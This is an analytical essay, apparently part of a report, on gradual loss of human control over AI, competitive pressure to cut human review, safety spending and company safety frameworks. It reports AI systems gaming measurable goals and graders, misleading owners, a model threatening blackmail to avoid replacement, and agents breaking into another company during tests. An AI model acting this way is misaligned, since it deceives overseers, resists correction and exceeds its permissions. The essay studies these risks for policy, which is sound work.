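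If one company stops reviewing a quarter of its decisions, then per decision it saves $2.50 on review, loses $0.50 to extra mistakes and earns $1 more for faster service. Its profit rises from $4 to $7. When its rivals do the same, the price drops by $2 and everyone is back to earning $4, with just as much incentive to cut review again.

| Round | Decisions reviewed | Market price | Typical company's profit | Profit of a company that returns to full review alone |
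| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100% | $104 | $4 | $4 |
| 1 | 75% | $102 | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | 50% | $100 | $4 | −$2 |
| 3 | 25% | $98 | $4 | −$5 |
| 4 | 0% | $96 | $4 | −$8 |

A company can return to full review alone and still make money as long as its rivals review more than two-thirds of their decisions. If they review less, it loses money and has to draw on its savings. Suppose it needs a year to build a safety record that customers would pay for, and has saved $4 for each decision it makes in a year. Those savings would last the year only if its rivals reviewed at least a third of their decisions. Somewhere between rounds 2 and 3, the company loses the ability to return to full review alone.

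The companies could still go back together, and each would again earn $4 a decision. Customers would lose $12, counting the higher price and the wait, but outsiders would be spared $15 of harm. But going back gets harder with time. If the market started with 1,000 reviewers and the number of decisions doubled every round, companies would employ 2,000 reviewers in round 3, while full review would require 8,000. Anyone who counted only reviewers would see no decline until round 4, when the companies dismissed them all.

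The outcome depends on who pays for mistakes. If each company also had to pay for the outsiders' losses, the first cut in review would lower its profit by $0.75 per decision, so it would keep its reviewers.

### Goals that people can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how a whole society could gradually hand over control to AI. Because training rewards what someone can measure, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, or to persuade voters than to help them decide. In this scenario, institutions rely increasingly on such systems because the measured results are good. Eventually, police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors own ever more valuable shares while their AI advisers mislead them about what their money achieves.

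For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. Later the world becomes too complicated for them to do this without AI, which itself pursues measurable goals. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. He adds that systems seeking influence for themselves could then turn this slow decline into a sudden loss of control.

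*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) puts more weight on competition. "Multipolar" means that many actors hold power and no single company or AI system takes over. In the paper's story, companies adopt AI management tools because companies without them fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, since they negotiate fastest, until they can make everything they need among themselves. Critch calls this network a "production web". It sells people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to persuade a court that it does harm. By the time people agree that it does, they depend on it for basic needs and can't shut it down. The web gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need but machines don't.

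Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending each time. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, regulators demand more reports from companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person soon catches up. Similarly, changing how one company behaves might achieve little while the competitive pressure remains.

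One reader who recommends Critch's essay still doubted its assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. This friction would at least give people more time to respond.

### Whether a loyal AI would let this happen

The systems in Christiano's story are misaligned. Critch thought fairly well-aligned systems could produce much the same result, and the two argued about it in the comments on Critch's essay. Christiano asked why an AI chief executive that served its shareholders would not explain to the board where things were heading. Critch replied that the board would have told it to stop checking in, because the meetings slowed the company down. The AI might warn that its decisions would then suit the board less well, but the board would tell it to go ahead anyway, while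 wishing that rival boards would stop doing the same.

Christiano considers it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its owners happy while drifting away from what they want. So the disagreement is partly about what "misalignment" means, but it is also about how much companies would lose to competitors by looking after people. Christiano thinks they would lose little. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 percent of their income, while one reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that this owner's share of the world economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives a smaller loss, of about a third.

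Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early stages, when organisations that ignored human values might gain enough of an advantage for others to copy them or invest in them.

Christiano's example includes the cost of providing for people, but not the cost of having people check decisions. In the freight market, checking puts a careful company at a disadvantage of up to $12 a decision, about an eighth of the price. If owners can trust their AI systems without checking them, Christiano's low estimate applies. If they can't, staying in control could cost far more than he assumes, and Critch's worry is more serious. Better alignment research would therefore help with the gradual route too, by reducing how much people have to check.

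Managing AI well might not be enough if alignment turns out to be hard. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes a world where society handles AI more competently than Christiano expects, but alignment is harder and the outcome worse than he expects.

### Selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a reason to think that AI systems could become less trustworthy even if many developers build safe ones. It applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and imitate the most successful.

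Hendrycks expects this process to favour "selfish" systems, meaning ones that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. One agent might have the rule "don't break the law" and another "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has more options, so it will sometimes do better. He also expects companies to remove human checks after the AI has gone months or years without needing correction.

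Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of agents have the looser rule and companies copy them 10 percent more often than other agents in each generation. These agents would make up half of the total after about 48 generations, which could pass quickly in software. But if customers and courts made companies copy them 10 percent less often, they would slowly disappear. The result depends on who or what decides which systems spread.

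This is the main objection in *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), which summarises a paper by Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but most are friendly because breeders chose friendly ones. People still decide which AI systems to build and release, and they mostly want helpful ones. Boudry adds that competition has not made flying dangerous, because airlines lose passengers if they seem unsafe.

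Boudry accepts that AI systems might become selfish if they competed without people choosing among them. That is a large concession, because Hendrycks fears that competition will lead people to stop choosing. Breeders can also select only for traits they can see, as Boudry's own quotation from Darwin mentions. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 suggest that AI developers have the same weakness, since training made the model more inclined to please whoever graded it.

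Nobody knows how strong these pressures are compared with human choice. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticized Hendrycks for relying on verbal arguments where economists and biologists would build a model. Without such a model, the three conditions show that selection can act on AI systems, but not which traits it will favor.

### Whether governments would step in

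Owners, voters and regulators can refuse to hand over decisions, as the freight companies could if a law required review. Kulveit and colleagues think this power to refuse may weaken just when people need it. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do their work. The second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people.

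About 60 percent of American GDP goes to workers, whose wages let them buy what they want. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of their influence over the economy unless they had another source of income. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse orders. Culture also depends on people. Ideas that ruin the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities, but AI systems could keep such ideas alive.

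One institution might protect people from another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on their taxes. They compare this to countries that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The comparison shows a danger, but not an inevitable one. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, though it already had strong democratic institutions.

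These changes could leave people wealthy but with little influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, or unable to secure even food and basic freedoms, which they call absolute disempowerment. Their evidence is better for relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment requires governments to keep failing to respond even as people's lives get visibly worse.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion of Critch's essay, thought governments would respond. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's $130 trillion in output, and China produced more than $14 trillion. A few governments could therefore force a slowdown, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries over threats much smaller than human extinction. Their AI advisers, if honest, would warn them in time. Critch feared that each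 step would be too small to unite leaders, and that by the time the danger was obvious, the people who favoured automation might hold most of the power.

Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that competing cultures would give up control in this way until humanity died out this century. Kulveit and colleagues quote his later estimate of a 50 percent chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Both figures are personal judgements rather than results from a model.

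Kulveit and colleagues support mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but call limits on AI's influence mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. If the law required full review in the freight market, a company that secretly did none would earn $16 a decision instead of $4. Inspectors and large fines could remove that advantage within one country, but would do less about competition from abroad.

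The gradual accounts also assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI will keep improving without interruption, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes in a critique of two of them. If progress stopped while companies still needed people for important work, people would keep much of the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

### How much people already delegate

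Some of the most detailed figures come from AI companies, which use their own tools heavily. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had not written any code himself for more than two months.

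People can let AI write code and still decide what to build. When Anthropic analysed Claude Code sessions, it found that users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The division was similar in an Anthropic research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Claude agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

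The human share of these decisions may shrink. Anthropic asked Claude what it would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time with the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time with the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these results don't show that Claude has better judgement overall.

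Code review is the closest real case to the freight market. Claude now checks changes to Anthropic's code before they go in. The company calculated that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Automated review can make software safer when it adds to human review. But the typical engineer there now adds eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Anthropic says human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up. The company would then have to slow down, find a faster way for people to check the code, or let them check less of it.

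Employees also correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier. Claude may be making fewer mistakes, or people may be watching it less closely, and we can't tell which from the figure alone. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Anthropic could still reverse course by adding less code or hiring more reviewers, though it would lose speed. Its figures don't show how much of this delegation is due to competition, since a company without rivals would want faster engineers too. They are also weak evidence about banks, hospitals or governments, because Anthropic is an unusual kind of company. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Those figures would be better evidence of who is in control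 than the share of code that AI writes.

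## Whether the risk gets too little money and effort

Developers could be spending too little on human review, monitoring and alignment research in three senses. They might spend less than they would agree to if each could trust the others to do the same. They might spend less than society would choose, since most of the people a disaster would hurt have no say in a company's budget. Or work on preventing loss of control might get less money than work on other AI risks of a similar size. Evidence for one of these claims is often of little use in judging the other two.

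### Safety research as a public good

Economists call something a public good if people can benefit without paying for it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Published safety research is close to a public good. If a company works out how to stop models from cheating their graders and publishes the method, its rivals can use it and the public is safer too, but the company pays the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit.

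Suppose three developers share all their safety research, and take these invented numbers. The first $1 billion a year lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 4 percentage points, and each further billion lowers it by half as much as the one before. A catastrophe would cost each developer $40 billion and the world, including the developers, $2 trillion. Another billion is worth spending if it prevents at least a billion in expected losses.

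| Whose losses count | Loss from a catastrophe | Research worth paying for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One developer's | $40 billion | $1 billion |
| All three developers' | $120 billion | $3 billion |
| Everyone's | $2 trillion | $7 billion |

The developers might not spend even the first $1 billion. A developer that pays for it gains $0.6 billion after costs, but would gain $1.6 billion if a rival paid instead, so each has a reason to wait. An agreement between the three could raise spending to $3 billion, but not to $7 billion, because the last $4 billion would mostly protect people outside the companies. Reaching $7 billion would take regulation, liability or public money.

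The argument is weaker for safety work that mainly protects the company doing it. A developer that monitors its own agents gets much of the benefit itself, through fewer break-ins and lawsuits. So companies probably neglect general alignment research more than guarding their own systems.

### What developers spend

Outsiders know little about how developers divide their resources. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed measuring three things: the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for research and development, and AI-driven research took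 about 12 percent.

The 6 percent leaves out computing power used to serve customers, so safety's share of the company's total must have been smaller. The racing companies in Gan's model devoted a larger share of their research computing power to safety, about 9 percent.

A small share of a huge budget can still be a lot of money. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If half of that went to research, which is only a guess, 6 percent of the research spending would be about $1.2 billion a year.

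*Safety Spending at Scale*, an online compilation, estimates that the world spends $700 million to $1.25 billion a year on AI safety, against more than $100 billion on capabilities. The estimate is weak, because related material on the same site uses a figure of about $500 million, and the compilation itself warns that the total depends heavily on how safety is defined. If Anthropic's computing power alone is worth anything like $1.2 billion, the global figure is either out of date or measures something else.

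The choice of comparison matters just as much. Anthropic's own figures imply that other research got about 16 times as much computing power as safety. The compilation puts the worldwide ratio at roughly 100 or 150 to 1. Tom's Hardware reported in June that the four largest cloud companies were on course to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure this year, which is over 500 times the compilation's estimate of safety spending. But this last ratio is a very poor measure of how developers divide their research, because many of the chips in those data centres are used to answer customers' questions and some are used to run safety tests.

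Infrastructure spending is better evidence of how much developers stand to gain from speed. Epoch AI, a research group, says OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs figure of more than $7 trillion for scaling up AI over five years. Developers have to earn a return on this spending, and OpenAI and Anthropic also have to justify the multi-trillion-dollar valuations at which they plan to go public.

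Estimates of staff numbers are even rougher. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) estimated in March that the people working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. If so, Anthropic greatly expanded the entire field's workforce when it later moved 100 or more technical employees to safety. The move also shows that a developer can quickly raise its effort when it decides to.

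### Money outside the companies

Donors and governments also pay for safety work, but it is hard to say how much of their money goes towards preventing loss of control. Some donors try to change the law instead of funding research. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported on this kind of spending before the US midterm elections. A campaign donation might help pass a rule that binds every developer, which in the example above is worth more than a small research grant, but it doesn't help explain why a model cheats. Whether to count it as safety spending therefore depends on what one wants to measure.

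More countries have also set up AI safety or security institutes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Overall, the report judges that work on responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with deployment. However, "responsible AI" is a much wider category than loss of control, and includes privacy and disputes over who owns an AI system. The institutes' budgets also cover risks other than loss of control. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute tests how well models could help an attacker, which mostly concerns misuse, though it has also caught a model exceeding its instructions during its tests.

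The same difficulty affects almost every total. OpenAI monitors its agents mainly to guard against loss of control, and Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training data to guard against misuse. But protecting a model's weights serves both purposes, because it keeps out thieves and makes it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself elsewhere. Anthropic's 6 percent covers all its safety work, without separating the two.

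The share of AI research papers that are about safety depends heavily on whether the count includes papers on models' false answers or on explaining their decisions. Counting papers also misses unpublished research, and a company racing its rivals may keep its most useful work private.

None of these figures can show by itself that spending is too low, because that depends on how much danger the next million dollars spent on safety would remove, compared with what else the money could buy. Brakes are a small part of the price of a car, but that doesn't mean carmakers spend too little on them. A share can also mislead about trends. Anthropic's spending on computing power was $433 million in 2023 and is now about 90 times that rate, so safety's share could have halved since then and safety would still get 45 times as much money.

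### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike to work out how to align AI systems far more capable than people. Shapira wrote at the time, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, that the team had four years to solve the main technical problems and that OpenAI had promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power.

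OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. According to half a dozen people who spoke to Fortune (2024), the computing power it received never came close to the 20 percent OpenAI had promised, and the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more safety researchers had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

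It was never clear exactly what OpenAI owed the team. Quartz reported that, according to one person who spoke to Fortune, the company had not settled whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. If the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, and the total then tripled every year, the promised share would have shrunk to less than 7 percent of the total after one year and about 2 percent after two. But the sources, some of whom may have had grievances, say the team received less than it was owed under any of these readings.

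This is better evidence of underinvestment than any ratio, because OpenAI chose the figure itself and then refused specific requests from people who knew what they wanted to do. It is weaker evidence that competition was the cause, because OpenAI might also have used the chips for products out of ordinary commercial ambition, or because it had made the promise for publicity and nobody had budgeted for it.

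After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This is separate from the 20 percent it pledged to superalignment. OpenAI says it won't charge customers for the monitoring. If the system covered a quarter of the company's computing, it would add 5 percent to the total. The contrast with superalignment fits the public-good argument fairly well, since OpenAI reportedly under-resourced research whose benefits anyone could have shared, but is paying for a system that protects OpenAI. However, it also had an embarrassing break-in to respond to in 2026, and no such incident in 2023.

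### How experts rank the danger

We can't say whether loss of control gets too little money and effort compared with other AI risks without knowing how large those risks are. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

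Each expert rated only risks in their own field. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts rated each risk twice, first assuming no new measures against AI risks and then assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

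| Risk | Experts in this field | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues used "competitive dynamics" to mean companies or states racing and so releasing unsafe systems. Experts rated its severity 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Only 0.05 points separate the top five risks, so the ranking means little. The experts estimated that practical measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, the largest proportional drop in the table. Perhaps they think racing is easier to restrain than the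 other dangers. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "practical" vague, so each expert could have imagined different policies, and some may have imagined an agreement that governments have so far failed to reach.

Loss of control was not one of the 24 risks. Misalignment comes closest, but "dangerous capabilities" also covers misaligned systems, along with malicious users, and "loss of human agency" covers the gradual handover of decisions. A race that led to a takeover by a misaligned system could count under at least three headings, so adding the percentages would count the same disaster several times.

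The percentages may be too high. The experts chose which risks to rate, and people tend to study what worries them. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments gave much lower chances of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, though they were estimating the chance of a disaster with hundreds of millions of deaths. When the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, competition was not among the five most common choices. On the other hand, the scale puts human extinction in the same category as a $100 billion loss, so the study hardly measures what concerns people who worry about loss of control mainly because it could be permanent.

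The experts also thought that users and the wider public were most exposed to AI risks, while developers of general-purpose AI and governments were most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues connect this to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others bear the cost. The experts' view is consistent with the economic argument but doesn't test it, and many of them probably already knew the argument. The study supports putting races and misalignment among the larger AI risks, but it didn't cover what anyone spends or which measures work, so it can't show that either risk gets less money than its size warrants.

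### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on what they do, rather than what they spend. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

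On the Future of Life Institute's scorecard of nine AI companies, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. All nine did badly in "existential safety", the area closest to loss of control, where Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. The scorecard's panel called companies' attempts so far "entirely inadequate" and objected that detecting a dangerous model does not prevent it from doing harm.

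The judges choose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of As and Fs. Several judges had publicly called for stronger AI rules before they took part. Ten of the indicators concern sharing information and only four concern existential safety, so a company that did good work but published little would score badly.

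The overall grades also combine very different issues. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, pointed out that Anthropic, the company with the best grade, was also the one the panel criticised for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a deadly strike on a girls' school in Iran. That charge is serious, but it concerns how people use a weapon and has little bearing on whether Anthropic could control a misaligned model.

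The spread of the grades suggests that competition alone doesn't determine how much effort companies put into safety. Anthropic and xAI sell similar products in the same market, yet the panel found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Managers evidently have some choice, and Anthropic has not fallen behind by doing more. Competition may still limit how much any company does. Even the best company got only a D+, which suggests that it is much easier to lead the others on safety than to do enough.

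### Would companies pay for it anyway?

One argument that the risk already gets enough investment is that an AI system that ignores instructions is a bad product. Customers won't hand their accounts or code to an agent they can't control, so developers have a commercial reason to fund alignment. Makers of polluting chemicals have no similar reason to clean up their waste. Mills reports that many people, including President Trump, also expect the threat of civil or criminal liability to keep companies careful. OpenAI's monitoring shows that a company will make a noticeable sacrifice for control even when no law requires it.

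This argument is right about faults that customers can see, but a reward-seeking model could satisfy every customer and still be dangerous in work that nobody checks. Commercial pressure could therefore lead developers to spend heavily on alignment and still underfund this problem. OpenAI also started paying for the extra monitoring only after its agents had broken into another company. If the monitoring is worth its cost now, it probably was in June too, which would mean that OpenAI had been spending too little even to serve its own interests.

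Some safety research also makes models more capable, for example by making them better at following complicated instructions. Companies will fund such work without encouragement, and a developer can present it as safety effort even if its main effect is to speed up the race. A rule that required developers to spend a certain share of their resources on safety would need a way to distinguish safety work from capability research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every job their chips run, including who ran it and on which model, and auditors to sort the jobs. They think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, the error could be as large as a company's whole safety programme. Their method would be better at detecting a big shift away from capability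 research than at checking a small quota for safety.

Anthropic expects its own numbers to change if developers agree on pacing. This is some evidence that companies would choose a different balance together than they do alone, though Anthropic's chief executive is campaigning for such an agreement.

### Whether more money would help

Safety research may need other things more than money. After the July attack, METR's investigators lacked time more than funds, and OpenAI already had the monitoring it had failed to use. More funding may also not make outside evaluators more independent, because Mills found that people distrust these evaluators partly for sharing investors and funders with the industry they examine.

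The benefit of giving safety more resources is easiest to model for computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a regulator who can take extra computing power for safety either from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research. Taking it from research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. Which option involves the smaller loss depends on how much customers would gain from those models.

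In the main version of Gan's model, moving chips from serving customers to safety research, and using more of them early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller to begin with. Early safety work is worth more because it makes every later stage less dangerous. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. Within the model's limits on lost service and delay, more safety effort therefore reduces the risk substantially without slowing capabilities. Without the regulator the model assumes, racing companies would cancel part of the gain by going faster. The results also depend on how much researchers learn from additional chips, which nobody has measured well.

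One way to tell whether safety work gets too little is to look at the projects companies reject. A 6 percent share might be enough if safety teams had all the chips and staff they could use, and 20 percent might be too little if managers were turning down promising experiments every week. Fortune's sources described such refusals at OpenAI, but that was in 2024 and at one company. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal processes and data, and they could ask for a list of the safety experiments it turned down.

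## How the risk is described, and what that does to attention

How much money and effort a danger gets depends partly on what people think it is. People usually tell one of three stories about the danger from AI: a villain gets hold of a powerful tool, a machine rebels against its makers, or ordinary organisations under pressure build something they can't control.

| Story | What it makes visible | Whom it blames | Remedy it suggests |
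| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The villain | Weapons, cyberattacks, stolen models | Criminals, terrorists, hostile states | Restrict access, guard the models, punish offenders |
| The rebel machine | Misalignment, deception, resistance to shutdown | The machine, and sometimes its designers | Alignment research, monitoring, ways to switch it off |
| The organisation under pressure | Deadlines, shortened tests, decisions handed to AI | Managers, or the incentives they face | Rules that bind all competitors, liability, outside inspection |

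One could describe the July attack on Hugging Face in all three ways. Until OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible, a reader could easily have imagined that criminals had carried it out. The headlines that followed, about a rogue model, were fair, but they left out OpenAI's decision to restart its tests before anyone understood what the agents had been doing.

Taken alone, the villain story suggests better security at Hugging Face. The rebel story suggests better training and monitoring, and the story about the organisation suggests a rule on when tests may resume. All three measures would help, but only the rule addresses why a competent company went ahead.

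The villain story can even make a race worse, because if the villain is a foreign government, keeping AI out of its hands becomes a reason to hurry. The rebel story presents loss of control as a serious risk, but it can leave readers thinking that the danger starts only when a machine acquires a will of its own, whereas the agents in July were trying to pass a test. The story about organisations explains why careful people take risks, but it is probably the hardest to turn into news because it has no obvious culprit and often no single event.

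### What the companies' documents cover

Safety frameworks give a rough idea of which scenario developers have in mind. Of the first four danger thresholds in Anthropic's current policy, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI and one concerns automated research. A model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without needing one of the world's few hundred relevant specialists.

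Anthropic's plans for these thresholds differ more than one would expect from the count. The company promises working defences against weapons, such as filters on the model's answers, controls on who may bypass the filters, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. For misaligned AI, it mainly promises public reports on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. Much of the text on automated research, the threshold closest to recursive self-improvement, is also about malicious people. Anthropic wants a developer at that threshold to make three safety arguments, two about people (outsiders and the developer's own staff) and only one about the model's goals.

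OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar balance. It sets thresholds and required safeguards for three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Several dangers closer to loss of control, including models that copy themselves, undermine safeguards or hide their abilities, are on a separate list of research topics and have no thresholds.

System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, give loss of control more space. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 already had a long chapter on alignment, including a test in which the model threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. A count of topics therefore depends on the kind of document. It is also weak evidence of effort, since a company can write one line about a danger and assign a hundred people to it. Whether a company promises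 to defend against a danger or to report on it is better evidence of what the company thinks it knows how to do.

Neither framework sets a threshold for competition, which is unsurprising because a threshold describes what a model can do and competition is a fact about the companies. Anthropic instead discusses competition in the introduction and an appendix. It also recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough, a remedy that fits the third story. But competitive pressure could still affect whether a company crosses the table's threshold for misaligned AI, which depends partly on how heavily people rely on the system and how much access it has to sensitive assets. A company in a hurry could cross it by giving an existing model more access, without making the model more capable.

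### Is misuse just easier to measure?

Developers have a reasonable defence for starting with weapons, which is that the risk is easier to measure. An evaluator can give volunteers a laboratory task with and without a model's help and compare the results. Misalignment is harder to test for because, as Anthropic's policy mentions, AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. OpenAI made measurability one of its five criteria for deciding which dangers get thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic chose to assess automated AI research before automated research in fields such as energy or robotics, partly because automated AI research is easier to assess.

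Misuse is also happening now. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin cites an Anthropic report on users in unnamed countries who tried to use Claude for research that could help them build biological weapons. Martin, who used to work on the US Treasury's reviews of foreign investment, says this kind of misuse worried people in government.

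The argument about measurement is better than the argument about time. After the July attack, loss of control was no longer a purely future danger. The difficulty of measuring a danger is also a reason to spend more on learning to measure it. If a framework gives firm safeguards only to measurable dangers, the others could go without them because nobody has funded a test. Safeguards against misuse, such as filters, also tend to slow developers down less. So the balance of topics would probably look much the same whether developers were choosing what they could measure or what would slow them down least, and the documents don't show which explanation is right.

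### What insiders said in September 2026

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon was 27, worked on pretraining and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing to build superintelligence that improves itself.

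Coxon's argument was mainly about organisations under pressure. As Stanciuc summarises it, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and he did not think private companies should make that decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about how seriously people there take the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

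Senior people at OpenAI said similar things. Curi and colleagues quote an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. Ball's warning is the closest to the idea of the rebel machine, although he compared such agents to companies or even societies.

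These statements are good evidence of what informed people believe, but weaker evidence that companies cut corners. Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only four months, told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried about what the pressure would do later. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate, and the post gave no calculation for it.

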